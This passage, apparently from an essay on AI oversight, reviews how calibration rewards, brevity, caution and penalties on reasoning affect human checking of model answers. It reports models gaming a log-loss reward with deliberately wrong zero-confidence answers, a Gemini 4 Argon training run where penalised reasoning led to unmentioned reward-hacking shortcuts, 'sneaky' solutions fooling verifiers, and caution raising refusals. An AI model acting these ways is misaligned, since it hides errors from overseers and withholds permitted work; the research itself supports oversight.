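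That last property is easy to lose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts the Brier score with log loss, another standard measure, which has no upper limit. If log loss replaced the squared term, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models learn to do this on realistic data, and sets out conditions that a reward must meet to prevent it. It also describes a range of rewards that favour underconfidence or overconfidence. A hospital might want a model that errs towards underconfidence, though its staff would then have to check more correct answers.

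Other rewards have a similar aim. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Stangel and colleagues' reward, which treats confidence as a bet on the answer, so a confident mistake receives the largest penalty. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the reward from Damani and colleagues and also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

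These rewards address the cause of overconfidence more directly than a penalty on words such as "undoubtedly" would, but they have two important limits for oversight. First, they require developers to check whether each answer was right, which they can do for maths problems and tested code but often not for legal advice or a business plan. Second, they train the number the model states, which may not match its prose. A model could state 60% confidence after three pages of assured argument. If the developer then ran preference training with raters who dislike hedges, that training might make the wording more certain again.

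### What developers say about concision

Developers now say they are working on clearer and leaner writing. According to Wu, Li and colleagues, Anthropic's release page for Claude Opus 5.5 responds to complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing, and says the model now puts its main point earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI published before-and-after examples for two of its GPT-6 models. The "after" versions have less stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail. These are stated goals and selected examples, so they don't show how much the models' everyday writing has changed.

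A shorter answer can take longer to read if its prose is denser. One user complained that GPT-6 Astra's prose was denser than that of earlier models and took more effort to read. A single complaint proves little, but hypothetical reading speeds illustrate the possible effect. At 240 words a minute, a reader finishes 600 plain words in 2.5 minutes. If dense prose slows her to 120 words a minute, 400 words take her 3.3 minutes.

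People who use a model can also ask for shorter answers, and OpenAI gave programmers a verbosity setting when it released GPT-5 in 2025. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) found that instructions to be concise work inconsistently across models. The researchers also tried making the model more likely to stop. This often cut answers off mid-sentence, yet they still passed an automatic test of whether they meant the same as the originals. A fixed target of around 200 words compressed answers to broad questions and lengthened some that had been short. A developer who looked only at word counts and similarity scores could have judged these results a success.

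### The costs of brevity and caution

In *Phare*, Giskard (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested how having to be brief affects models' accuracy. The researchers asked 17 models questions based on false stories, many from satirical websites, and gave them either neutral instructions or instructions such as "Answer the question briefly". One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. There was no such plan, but one model answered Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments.

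Brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, by up to 20%. Dora suggests this is because a model needs space to say that a premise is wrong, explain why and supply the facts, whereas it can go along with the story in a few words. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it separately.

The models are now outdated, and AI judges decided which answers were false. The questions were chosen for their false premises, so the result doesn't show that brief answers to ordinary questions are less accurate. But overseers sometimes ask questions that contain a mistaken assumption. If an engineer asks why a change caused a crash when it didn't, a model limited to one sentence is less likely to correct the mistake.

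A short answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. "The clause is enforceable" may be correct in most places and wrong in the one where the client does business. The developer could instead reward caution, but the system can then learn to hedge out of habit, even when it is likely to be right. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A hedged answer is then only 40% likely to be right, so an overseer knows which answers to check first. If training leads the system to hedge 90% of its wrong answers and 85% of its right ones, a hedged answer is 79% likely to be right. That is almost the same as the 80% for all answers, so the hedges barely help her find the errors.

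Telling models to sound cautious and uncertain also makes them refuse more. When Hosking and colleagues did this, refusals rose from 3.5% of answers to 24%. An overseer can't accept a false claim from a refusal, but she also has no work to review.

### Penalising what a model admits

Training that targets the text can hide a problem without removing it. In October 2026, Google reported an example with its Gemini 4 Argon model involving reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a shortcut that defeats its purpose, such as rigging a test instead of fixing the code. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

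Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, terms associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled ($1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$), while the number mentioned fell by only about 10%.

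In a similar run where the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it fairly clear that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

Anyone who monitored that run by searching the reasoning for suspicious terms would have thought the model was improving. The experiment concerned reasoning, not finished answers, but something similar could happen with style. If raters mark down a report for admitting that a test failed, the developer may get a model that runs fewer tests or leaves out failures. Raters should therefore reward an honest account of a problem even when it makes the work look worse.

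### Training answers that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, rewarded models for making their solutions to school maths problems easy to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right. A larger model was rewarded in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled it. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process, which made the verifier harder to fool.

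People also judged the solutions within a limited time. As training went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder to check, so greater accuracy doesn't automatically make solutions easier to check. Making solutions easy to check also meant that the model gained less accuracy than it otherwise could have.

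This is the best evidence that a change in training can help human reviewers, but it is limited to outdated models and school maths, which has definite answers and short solutions. The sneaky solutions also show that training against a weak checker can produce errors that people find harder to catch. The benefit to overseers depends on the developer rewarding only correct answers, which is difficult when nobody can mark the work with certainty.

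The other remedies have changed automatic measures. Length corrections have changed leaderboard positions and reward scores, balanced data has produced shorter answers that AI judges sometimes preferred, and calibration rewards target how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. None of the experiments on these remedies compared how many errors human reviewers caught in a mix of right and wrong answers from a model before and after the change.

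Calibration rewards seem the most likely of these to help, because readers can make use of wording that matches a model's real confidence. They would help only if the model's wording reflects the confidence it has learned to state. Training for shorter answers would probably help less, since it would mainly give reviewers more time for checking and might remove the caveat that would have told them what to check.
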